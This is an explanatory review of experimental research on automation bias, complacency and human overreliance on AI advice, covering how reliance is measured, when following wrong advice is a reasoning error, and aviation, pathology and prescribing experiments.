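# How robust is the experimental evidence for automation bias and AI overreliance?

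## What automation bias and overreliance are, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency of people who use an automated aid to follow its output when that output is wrong, or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Such aids include autopilots, spell-checkers, programs that read X-rays and chatbots. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. An omission error is failing to act because no warning came, as when an office worker sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it.

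The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, were studying the effects of adding computers to cockpits to reduce human error. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka argued that such aids may do less to eliminate human error than to create new kinds of it.

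Automation bias matters more now that human review has become a common safeguard for AI. The World Health Organization holds that final medical decisions should remain with humans, a principle that *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) calls sound but threatened by automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same concern about legal procedures that rely on a human decision when a machine in fact directs it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias persists with new AI tools, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions. A reviewer who approves nearly everything catches few errors, so the value of human review depends on how often people follow wrong advice, which is difficult to measure.

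Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than one should. A shopkeeper who stops counting the till because the software's totals have matched all month is complacent, even if the totals keep matching. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for attention, and reports it in experts as well as novices. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the terms interchangeably. They are measured differently, however, with complacency measured by how often a person looks at the underlying data and automation bias by the decisions that person gets wrong.

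Overreliance, the usual term in research on AI, means accepting AI advice that is wrong, as when a student replaces the correct date of a battle with a chatbot's wrong one. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when a driver disbelieves a satnav's accurate warning of a traffic jam. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. To save time, people may rely on a system they only half trust, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what they did.

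### Four outcomes when a person sees advice

In most recent experiments, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. The first answer and the advice can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. If the question is yes/no, the final answer then either matches the advice or contradicts it.

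| First answer | Advice | Final answer matches the advice | Final answer goes against the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right answer kept | Right answer dropped (underreliance on some definitions) |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong answer kept (overreliance on some definitions) | Own error corrected despite the advice |

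Researchers agree about the two middle rows, where the person and the AI start out disagreeing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used scheme, developed by Max Schemmer and colleagues, that counts only those rows. It excludes the others because when the person's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same thing. An older convention uses only the final answer, so anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice counts as having overrelied. Raees and Papangelis found ten papers following each convention and two following a third.

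Both conventions are defensible. A wrong diagnosis matters just as much to the patient if the doctor was already wrong before the AI agreed, which supports the older count. But that count treats errors that people would have made alone as effects of the advice. The narrower count avoids this, but it misses people who doubted their wrong answer until the AI agreed with it.

### One participant, many figures

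Suppose a participant judges 100 yes/no cases with help from an AI that is wrong on 20 of them. On those 20, the participant's first answer is right 12 times and wrong 8 times. After seeing the AI's advice, the participant switches to the wrong answer on 6 of the 12 and keeps the 8 wrong answers, which match the advice. The participant's final answer therefore matches wrong advice 14 times.

The follow rate is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the final answer matches the aid's, which here is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The switch rate is how often people changed to the wrong answer when they were right at first and the aid was wrong, which here is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Those six switches are 6% of all 100 cases. A risk ratio divides the number of errors with the aid by the number without it. On the 20 wrong-advice cases, that is 14 divided by 8, or 1.75, which could be reported as "75% more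 errors".

Other measures also use the 80 cases where the AI was right. Suppose the participant's first answer was right in 52 of these and wrong in 28, and the participant corrected 18 of the 28 after seeing the advice.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | Final answers matching wrong advice ÷ wrong-advice cases | 14/20 = 70% |
| Switch rate | Right answers given up for wrong advice ÷ cases first right with wrong advice | 6/12 = 50% |
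| Harmful switches per disagreement | The same switches ÷ all cases where first answer and advice differed | 6/40 = 15% |
| Harmful switches per case | The same switches ÷ all cases | 6/100 = 6% |
| Risk ratio | Errors with advice ÷ errors without it, on wrong-advice cases | 14/8 = 1.75 |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong answers corrected by right advice ÷ cases first wrong with right advice | 18/28 = 64% |
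| Switch fraction | All switches to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the two differed | 24/40 = 60% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers matching the advice ÷ all cases | 84/100 = 84% |
| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 76/100 = 76% |

Several of these measures have other names. In Schemmer's scheme, "relative self-reliance" is one minus the switch rate. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the scheme's formulas. Raees and Papangelis, in their appendix, define "over-reliance" as the measure that is 15% in the third row, although many papers use that word for the measure that is 70%.

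The participant was 64% accurate alone and 76% accurate with the AI. This is augmentation, meaning that the person did better with the AI than without it. There was no synergy, which would require the person and AI together to beat the better of the two alone, here the AI at 80%. A researcher could truthfully report either that advice raised accuracy by 12 points or that the participant accepted 70% of the AI's mistakes.

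The same is true of published figures. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong on 25% of trials, and participants overrode wrong advice on 9.7% of all trials. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 15% of all trials, or about 61% of the trials where the advice was wrong. The paper emphasizes that overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one (20.8% of trials against 9.7%). But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so participants who overrode at random would have introduced three errors for every one they corrected. The actual participants rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they could tell the two apart, though not well.

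*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a 7% rate of automation bias among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and compares it with rates of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This does not show that pathologists are many times more careful than the people who followed 61% of wrong advice, because the 7% counts right first assessments that wrong advice overturned, while the 61% also includes people who might have been wrong anyway. Figures from different studies often have to be recalculated on the same basis before they can be compared, and papers do not always report the counts needed to do this.

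Some experiments never record a first answer and instead compare people who had the AI with a separate group who did not, so researchers cannot see which individuals changed their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of several datasets, infers these changes from the difference between the two groups on each case. Where the whole unaided group agreed with the AI, the analysis sets acceptance of advice to zero. This is defensible, but it lowers the average by including cases in which nobody had any advice to accept or resist.

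### Estimates, missed warnings and chatbots

When the answer is a number, researchers usually turn to the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, they have moved half the distance to the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI.

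The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out, it is unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who first estimates 58, sees advice of 60 and gives a final estimate of 64 has a weight of 3. Moving away from the advice produces a negative weight. Many researchers clip weights to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted.

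The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate. A final estimate close to the AI's may come from someone who moved a long way towards it, in which case the weight is high, or from someone who started there, in which case it is low. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes an experiment that added the measure to separate such cases. The weight does not show whether the advice was right or whether following it was unreasonable.

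These formulas don't cover omission errors, because there is no advice to accept. Researchers instead count the events that people miss when the aid doesn't flag them, and compare that count with the number missed by people working without an aid.

Reliance on chatbots is even harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues note that measures of agreement and switching require a single answer, given at one moment, that is either right or wrong. But a chatbot's reply may be partly right, and a user may accept its argument while rejecting its recommendation, or form a view over a dozen exchanges. The few experiments on reliance on language models have mostly asked participants to judge whether factual statements are true or false, a task that fits the measures better than it reflects how people use these systems.

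### Freedom in the choice of measure

In Skitka's NASA report, the result depends on which events are counted. Eighty students performed simulated flights in which 100 events called for a response. Half of the students had a monitoring aid, which stayed silent on six of the events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Over all 100 events, however, they responded correctly to an average of 88.67, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid. In the abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) state that participants without the aid "out-performed" those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed but not of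 the session as a whole.

Even on a common scale, the aid's measured effect depends on which events are counted. The most common effect size in this field, Hedges' g, is the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Calculated with the variances in Skitka's report, g is about 1.5 for the aid's harm on the silent events and about 0.5 for its benefit overall.

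Both numbers are correct, and which one matters depends on how much harm a missed event does, which in a cockpit may be a great deal. But researchers can mislead if they choose among measures after seeing the results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists flexible outcome definitions among the choices that can produce a significant result from weak evidence, even when nobody intends to mislead. Among the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 some form of overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 8 the switch fraction. A team that calculates several of these and leads with the most striking one has had several chances at a striking result, apart from any publication bias. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 replication project in psychology, in which 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications reached statistical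 significance. That project sampled psychology in general, so it is a reason for caution about automation bias but does not estimate how much of the evidence would fail to replicate.

The usual remedy is preregistration, which means recording the hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. It does not force researchers to report everything. Von Felten and colleagues preregistered their experiment but left some of the registered hypotheses out of the paper, citing brevity. The registration is public, so readers can look up which ones.

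Preregistration does not improve ecological validity, which is how closely a study's task, participants, stakes and error rates match the setting its readers care about. Of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's set, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

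## When following wrong advice is a reasoning error

The follow rate counts only cases where the aid was wrong, which researchers can identify because they have the right answers. Participants have to decide whether to follow the advice without knowing if it is right. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast gives a 90% chance of rain will also carry it on the days it stays dry, but that isn't a bias. Whether a participant reasoned badly in following wrong advice depends on what they had reason to believe at the time.

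### How often a sensible person follows wrong advice

Suppose a person answering yes/no questions is right with probability h, and an AI is right with probability a. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one is no guide to whether the other is mistaken. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the AI is right is a(1 − h), and the probability that only the person is right is h(1 − a). When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is therefore:

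a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

With h = 0.7 and a = 0.9, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. It is above one half whenever a is greater than h, so a person who knows both accuracies and has no other clue should follow the AI every time. That person will be right in 90% of cases instead of 70%, with a follow rate of 100%.

The table compares this policy with three others over 100 cases. The last policy uses the person's own confidence as a clue. For it, we assume that the person feels sure on 20 cases and is right on 19 of those, and on 51 of the other 80. The AI is right on 90% of the cases in each group.

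| Policy when the two disagree | Right final answers | Follow rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep own answer | 70 | 30% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 80 | 65% | 50% |
| Follow the AI | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the AI unless sure | 91 | 81% | 73% |

The coin-tosser has a lower follow rate than the person who always follows the AI, but makes twice as many mistakes. Even the best policy in the table has a follow rate of 81%, which a paper could easily report as severe overreliance.

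The participant in the previous section's worked example accepted most of the AI's mistakes, yet would have got four more answers right by following it every time. The same is true of the real participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, whose accuracy would have been about 11 percentage points higher if they had never overridden the AI.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction in published work. When people using an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definitions to such results often attribute most of the lost accuracy to people accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance.

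Raees and Papangelis judge reliance by whether people can tell right advice from wrong, rather than by accuracy. They argue that users who accept everything from a highly accurate system are merely complying, not relying on it appropriately, even if their results improve. It is useful to know whether a human reviewer can tell right advice from wrong, but a person who fails to do so may have lacked the information needed to distinguish them.

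### Clues, shared errors, costs and harms

The benchmark changes once the person knows something about the particular case. With the accuracies above, the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement are 27 to 7, or about 3.9 to 1. A clue that is five times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right divides those odds by five, and the person should then override. A clue that is only twice as likely isn't enough. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the odds would start at about 42 to 1, and the person would need a far stronger clue to justify overriding it. It is therefore more reasonable to follow advice that looks somewhat strange when the AI is more accurate.

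Errors are rarely independent, since a blurred image or an ambiguous question can mislead both the person and the AI. Suppose they are both wrong on 8 cases in 100, instead of the 3 that independence would give. The AI is then right in 22 of the 24 disagreements. With no other clue, the person should still side with whichever of the two is more accurate, because shared errors never show up as disagreements. But the follow rate becomes almost meaningless as a measure of influence. A person who ignored the AI completely would still match it on 8 of its 10 errors, a follow rate of 80%. Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since an answer that both give is right about 89% of the time, compared with 95% under independence.

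Checking an AI's work can take more time than it saves. Suppose an AI enters invoices into a company's accounts and gets 1 in 100 wrong, and each wrong entry later takes an hour to fix. Each unchecked entry then adds an average of 36 seconds of later work. If a check takes a minute, the clerk should skip it, and will miss every error. If the AI got 1 in 10 wrong, the average would be six minutes, and the clerk should check every entry. The same reasoning would give the clerk an error-detection rate of zero with the more accurate system and close to 100% with the less accurate one.

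When one kind of error does much more harm than the other, following advice that is probably right can be a mistake. Suppose an inspector thinks a bolt is cracked and the AI classes it as sound. Half of all bolts are cracked, and the accuracies are the same as before for both cracked and sound bolts. The inspector has only a 21% chance of being right. But if leaving a cracked bolt in place does ten times as much harm as replacing a sound one, the inspector should still replace the bolt, because the break-even ratio is just under four.

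The harm that matters to the decision-maker may also differ from the harm to everyone else. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were especially reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this to institutional incentives and do not count it as automation bias. An experiment that recorded only the judges' decisions could not distinguish this behaviour from automation bias.

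These calculations assume that people know how accurate they and the AI are, but participants often have to guess or rely on what the researchers tell them. If researchers describe an AI as 90% accurate and then make it wrong on half the trials, participants who follow it are responding sensibly to false information, at least until they have had enough feedback to notice that the AI is less accurate than described.

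### Separating too much reliance from badly placed reliance

Guo and colleagues turn this reasoning into measures. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's, which is the same as the switch fraction. They calculate what that share would be for an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice. By this definition, people overrely when they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, so a single acceptance of wrong advice is not overreliance.

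The scheme also measures how much mistakes lower the score. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better, and the benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. In the table above, these are 90 and 91 if confidence is the only clue. Guo and colleagues divide the gap between people's scores and the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, while discrimination loss comes from following it about as often as one should but in the wrong cases. For example, someone who follows the AI unless sure will follow it in about 92% of disagreements. Someone who follows it in 92% of disagreements picked at random will get about 88 answers right instead of 91, and all of that loss is discrimination loss.

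This distinction changes how to interpret one well-known experiment. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve the results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal in every condition, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good.

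They also reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that following it every time was close to ideal, and participants did worse than that in every condition with AI predictions. Accepting wrong advice in that experiment is poor evidence of a bias, because participants had little to gain by trusting themselves. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy rate lost less performance from failing to tell right advice from wrong than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction.

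The benchmark has a weakness when every case is different, as with reviews or exam questions. Guo and colleagues' main estimates treat the observed cases as all the possible cases, so their ideal decision-maker in effect knows the right answer to each. This reintroduces hindsight and can exaggerate how much participants lost through poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues describe the figure as an upper bound, and report that a more cautious version, which groups similar cases together, supports the same conclusions.

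### The dispute over complacency

Complacency means checking less often than one should, so a researcher who wants to show it needs to know how often one should check. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to complacency research in 2000. The right rate depends on how often the system fails, how much harm a missed failure does and what else the operator could be doing. Even an operator who checks at that rate will miss some failures. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for one minute and the best schedule, given the operator's other work, is a look every five minutes. The operator will miss four faults out of five. A count of missed faults therefore cannot establish complacency, although researchers have often used it to do so.

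Moray later added that talk of complacency blames operators when the fault often lies in the tool's design, as Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) report in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* They cite a similar argument by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that operators may know an aid is unreliable and still depend on it to save their attention for other tasks. This fits the finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, and it suggests that an apparent lapse may be a reasonable way to divide one's effort.

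Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, go further and object to the concept of complacency itself. They class it as a folk model, an everyday idea presented as a scientific one. They argue that it replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into parts that researchers can measure. They also argue that it cannot be falsified. If investigators conclude that a pilot missed a warning through complacency, and their only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, no observation could prove them wrong. Their third objection is that people apply the term to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to study what operators do instead of inferring uncertain states of mind.

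*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014) offers a compromise on two related concepts, workload and situation awareness. It treats them as products of the procedures that measure them, useful if they help predict performance, without claiming that they correspond to something real inside the operator. Researchers can keep the concept of complacency on similar terms if they measure checking directly, for instance by recording which instruments a person consults. This answers the charge of circularity but not Moray and Inagaki's objection, because a record of how often someone checked still needs a standard to compare it with.

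In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced alarms that failed to sound, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced the failures became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors than the others. But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that the training had no effect on how people treated the diagnoses. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that complacency is a single state of mind. It is roughly what we would expect from sensible people who had learned something about the alarms and nothing about the diagnoses.

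### Other causes of the same errors

Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found that it made some readers miss cancers they would otherwise have caught, including readers who said they distrusted it. They described several ways this could happen, some of which don't involve relying on the software. False marks take time to dismiss, leaving less time to search the rest of the image. A correct mark surrounded by obviously false ones may also look false, so the reader ignores it. In that case the reader rejects good advice, but the error would appear in the results as a cancer missed with computer support.

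Other mechanisms involve reasonable reliance. Readers learn, correctly, that unmarked areas rarely contain cancer, and search them less. They also know that a screening programme cannot recall everyone, so if the software leads them to recall more patients, they may demand stronger signs before recalling a patient whose image has no marks. They may then miss fewer cancers overall but miss a few that they would have caught unaided. Some mechanisms are less reasonable, such as a tendency to leave the work to the computer simply because it is there, much as people make less effort in a group.

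Alberdi and colleagues drew this list of plausible causes from their own case study and earlier research. They describe it as incomplete, and they did not measure how much each cause contributes. Still, the list shows why comparing error rates with and without an aid cannot establish a reasoning error. The comparison can show that the aid did harm on certain cases, which is often what a safety engineer needs to know, but a remedy aimed at the wrong cause may fail. For example, making readers record a verdict before they see the marks might stop them from searching less, but it takes time, and lack of time is another cause on the list.

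### When the contrary evidence was in plain view

These criticisms are weakest where people could easily see that the advice was wrong. In a 1992 cockpit simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine, despite contrary readings on their instruments, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The student participants in Skitka's flight simulations knew that their aid was fallible and, as Alberdi and colleagues point out, that all the other instruments were 100% reliable. Anyone who saw a contrary reading on one of those instruments and still followed the aid was making a mistake, however accurate the aid had been. Participants followed about 65% of the wrong directives.

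The rate at which participants follow wrong advice doesn't show whether they first checked other evidence, such as a gauge. Skipping the gauge was a mistake only if reading it was worth the effort, and judging that requires knowing how often participants should have checked. Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as following an aid without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, and strong automation bias as following it after taking that evidence into account. They don't call it bias if there was no such evidence or if reaching it would have taken unreasonable effort. By that standard, many of the errors that experiments count as automation bias don't qualify.

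Clear cases of the strong kind are harder to find. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach's team in which pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI and replaced their own assessment with the AI's 67 times. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and made a correct one wrong in 38. These counts are more informative than the 7% rate of automation bias because they include helpful changes as well as harmful ones. On balance, the pathologists would have done slightly better to ignore the AI. But a split of 38 to 29 could easily occur by chance if the changes were as likely to help as to harm.

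Their other example is a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among those who had already judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect. Players who followed the AI's advice acted against their own assessment, but whether they were wrong to do so depends on how good they had reason to think the AI was. The size of the effect doesn't show this.

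Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who follow wrong advice because they lack confidence in their own judgment aren't always deferring rationally. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data contained few people with this kind of work, but defers to it because it has usually been right. They argue that if the decision proves wrong, it was biased, whatever the officer's confidence.

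The example is a good one, but whether the officer should defer depends on how accurate the AI and the officer each are for applicants like this one, not on the outcome. If the AI is right 90% of the time in general but only 55% of the time for people with irregular incomes, and the officer is right about them 60% of the time, the officer should not defer, even if the applicant later defaults. Judging the officer by the result repeats the mistake of judging participants only on the cases where the aid was wrong.

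### Objections that remain when following pays

Someone who always follows a more accurate AI makes the best use of it but doesn't improve on its accuracy. In the earlier example, the person and the AI together are right on 90% of cases, the same as the AI alone. If the person is there to catch the AI's errors, the arrangement has failed, even though the person has reasoned well. A very high follow rate can therefore be good evidence that human review isn't working without being evidence of bias. For many safety questions, whether the review works matters more than whether the person is biased.

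Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify. They object on moral grounds to operators who have weighed the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. They argue that these operators fail in a duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high, and that their autonomy suffers too. In one version of the autonomy argument, the operators act on beliefs that conflict with each other; in another, habitual deference weakens people's sense of themselves as legitimate decision-makers.

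The charge of conflicting beliefs is the weakest part of the argument, and Jovchevski and colleagues themselves think it applies only to some cases. A person can consistently think "this looks safe to me" and "the system is right more often than I am", and act on the second thought, as patients do when they take a doctor's advice. The argument from duty is more persuasive where an institution has appointed someone specifically to give a second opinion. A reviewer who copies the first opinion has not done that job, and leaves people who rely on two independent judgments with only one.

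Alberdi and colleagues note that an aid can reduce risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. A doctor who always follows such an aid may have an excellent overall record while failing patients in those groups.

### What a study must report to show a bias

People can follow wrong advice without reasoning badly. To show that they reasoned badly, a study has to report enough for readers to work out what a sensible participant would have done.

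| What to report | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Participants' unaided accuracy on the same cases | The value of h |
| The AI's accuracy, in the experiment and in any training before it | The value of a |
| How often both were wrong on the same case | Separating errors the advice caused from errors people would have made anyway |
| What researchers told participants about the AI, and what feedback they gave | What participants could reasonably believe about its accuracy |
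| What evidence against the wrong advice was available, and how long it took to check | Whether there was good reason to override, or to look |
| Rewards and penalties for each type of error and for slowness | Which mistakes were worth avoiding |

The evidence for a bias is strong if people who know how accurate they and the AI are do worse with the advice than alone, or if they follow it after reading an instrument that they know is reliable and that contradicts it. The evidence is weak if a paper reports only how often people followed an AI that was usually right. Much of the information in the first three rows already exists, because most recent experiments record a first answer before showing the advice. Anyone with the original data can therefore calculate how accurate the participants and the AI were, and compare the participants with a person who always followed the AI.

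## Simulator and laboratory experiments with conventional automation

The first experiments on complacency and automation bias used alarms, monitoring aids and fault-finding programs. Researchers chose in advance which failures to stage, and often left accurate instruments where participants could see them. So these studies come closer than many later AI experiments to showing that people who followed a wrong aid had good reason to know better. Their main weakness is that each participant encountered very few failures.

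### Monitoring while busy with other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

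After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those using one with variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

The failures were therefore easy to see for anyone who was looking, so the busy participants who missed them must have been attending to something else. It is harder to say whether they divided their attention badly because, as Moray and Inagaki pointed out, they also had to steer an aircraft. Participants had good reason to check a routine more often if its quality kept changing, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect sensible behaviour. That defence is weaker for participants whose routine was constantly poor, since it left plenty of failures to catch.

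### The false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. One event was a false report of an engine fire.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials of this kind on a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. When the crew-alerting system gave a false engine fire warning, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

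Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots in the 1998 study and in a 2001 follow-up justified the shutdown by citing several indicators that they "remembered" confirming the fire, none of which had been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and attributes it to experience, which leads pilots to see what they expect to see. If so, the pilots didn't knowingly choose the computer over their instruments, because they believed that the two agreed. But the pilots may have formed these false memories only afterwards, while explaining the shutdown, in which case the memories can't have caused it.

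The choice of event also matters. Shutting down a healthy engine is a serious mistake, but leaving a burning engine running may lose the aircraft. It can therefore be right to act on a warning that is probably false, as with the inspector and the cracked bolt. This could justify a shutdown by a pilot who had checked the other indicators and was still unsure, but it does not excuse failing to check them, unless the pilot thought there was no time.

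### Adding a group without the aid

A study cannot show that an aid caused errors if every participant had the aid. Skitka acknowledged that her group had assumed automation makes people less vigilant, and she designed the student experiment published in 1999 to test that assumption.

The 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges. A gauge that strayed into its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. The aid gave no alert for six events, and students who had it missed 41% of them. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same six events, so the gap isn't explained by how hard the events were to notice.

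No such comparison exists for the wrong directives, because students without an aid had no directives to follow. Of the 39 students with the aid, one followed none of the six wrong directives, two followed one, and nine followed all six. The number followed varied between students with about twice the variance that chance would produce if everyone were equally prone to the error, so the average follow rate of 65% describes few of them well.

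On average, these students underestimated the aid, thinking it gave the right directive about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, which makes sense. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered these questions after the session, so they may have been describing what they had just done rather than an attitude that led them to do it.

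Skitka then ran a similar simulation with 144 students, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Neither figure differed significantly between individuals and pairs. This is weak evidence that a second person doesn't help, because with 48 individuals, 48 pairs and the reported spread, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one event in six or larger. The second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and so wasn't only there to check.

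### Recording what people check

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues used a simulated process plant in which the operator can look up the readings needed to verify an aid's diagnosis, so researchers can record who checked. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites two of the group's 2008 experiments, one on training (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey) and one on failures that the aid missed (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey). Both linked commission errors to looking at less of the information needed to check the aid. But in the group's experiments published in 2010 and 2012, some people accepted a wrong diagnosis after looking at everything they needed to reject it, which Lyell and colleagues call "looking but not seeing".

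Lyell and colleagues tested automation bias in a more familiar task. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that would do harm, and a clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The system gave no alerts for three patients, correctly flagged the harmful medicine for another three, and for the last three failed to flag the harmful medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to these three conditions.

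| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the harmful medicine (omission error) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out the safe medicine (commission error) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

This experiment has the clearest design in this section because it separates the benefit of correct alerts from the harm of wrong ones, and measures both against the same people working without alerts. Students missed 78% of the harmful medicines that the system failed to flag, but they would have missed 49% without alerts, so the system's failure to flag them accounts for 29 percentage points. The same subtraction gives 38 points in Skitka's experiment. The two effects look similar in percentage points, but their risk ratios are very different, at about 1.6 for the medical students and 14 for the students in the flight simulation, who missed almost nothing when they worked unaided.

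Correct alerts reduced missed errors by 41 percentage points, which was more than missing alerts increased them. If students always behaved as they did here, alerts would reduce the number of harmful prescriptions as long as they caught more than about 41% of them. This estimate leaves out the safe medicines that patients would miss because of false alarms.

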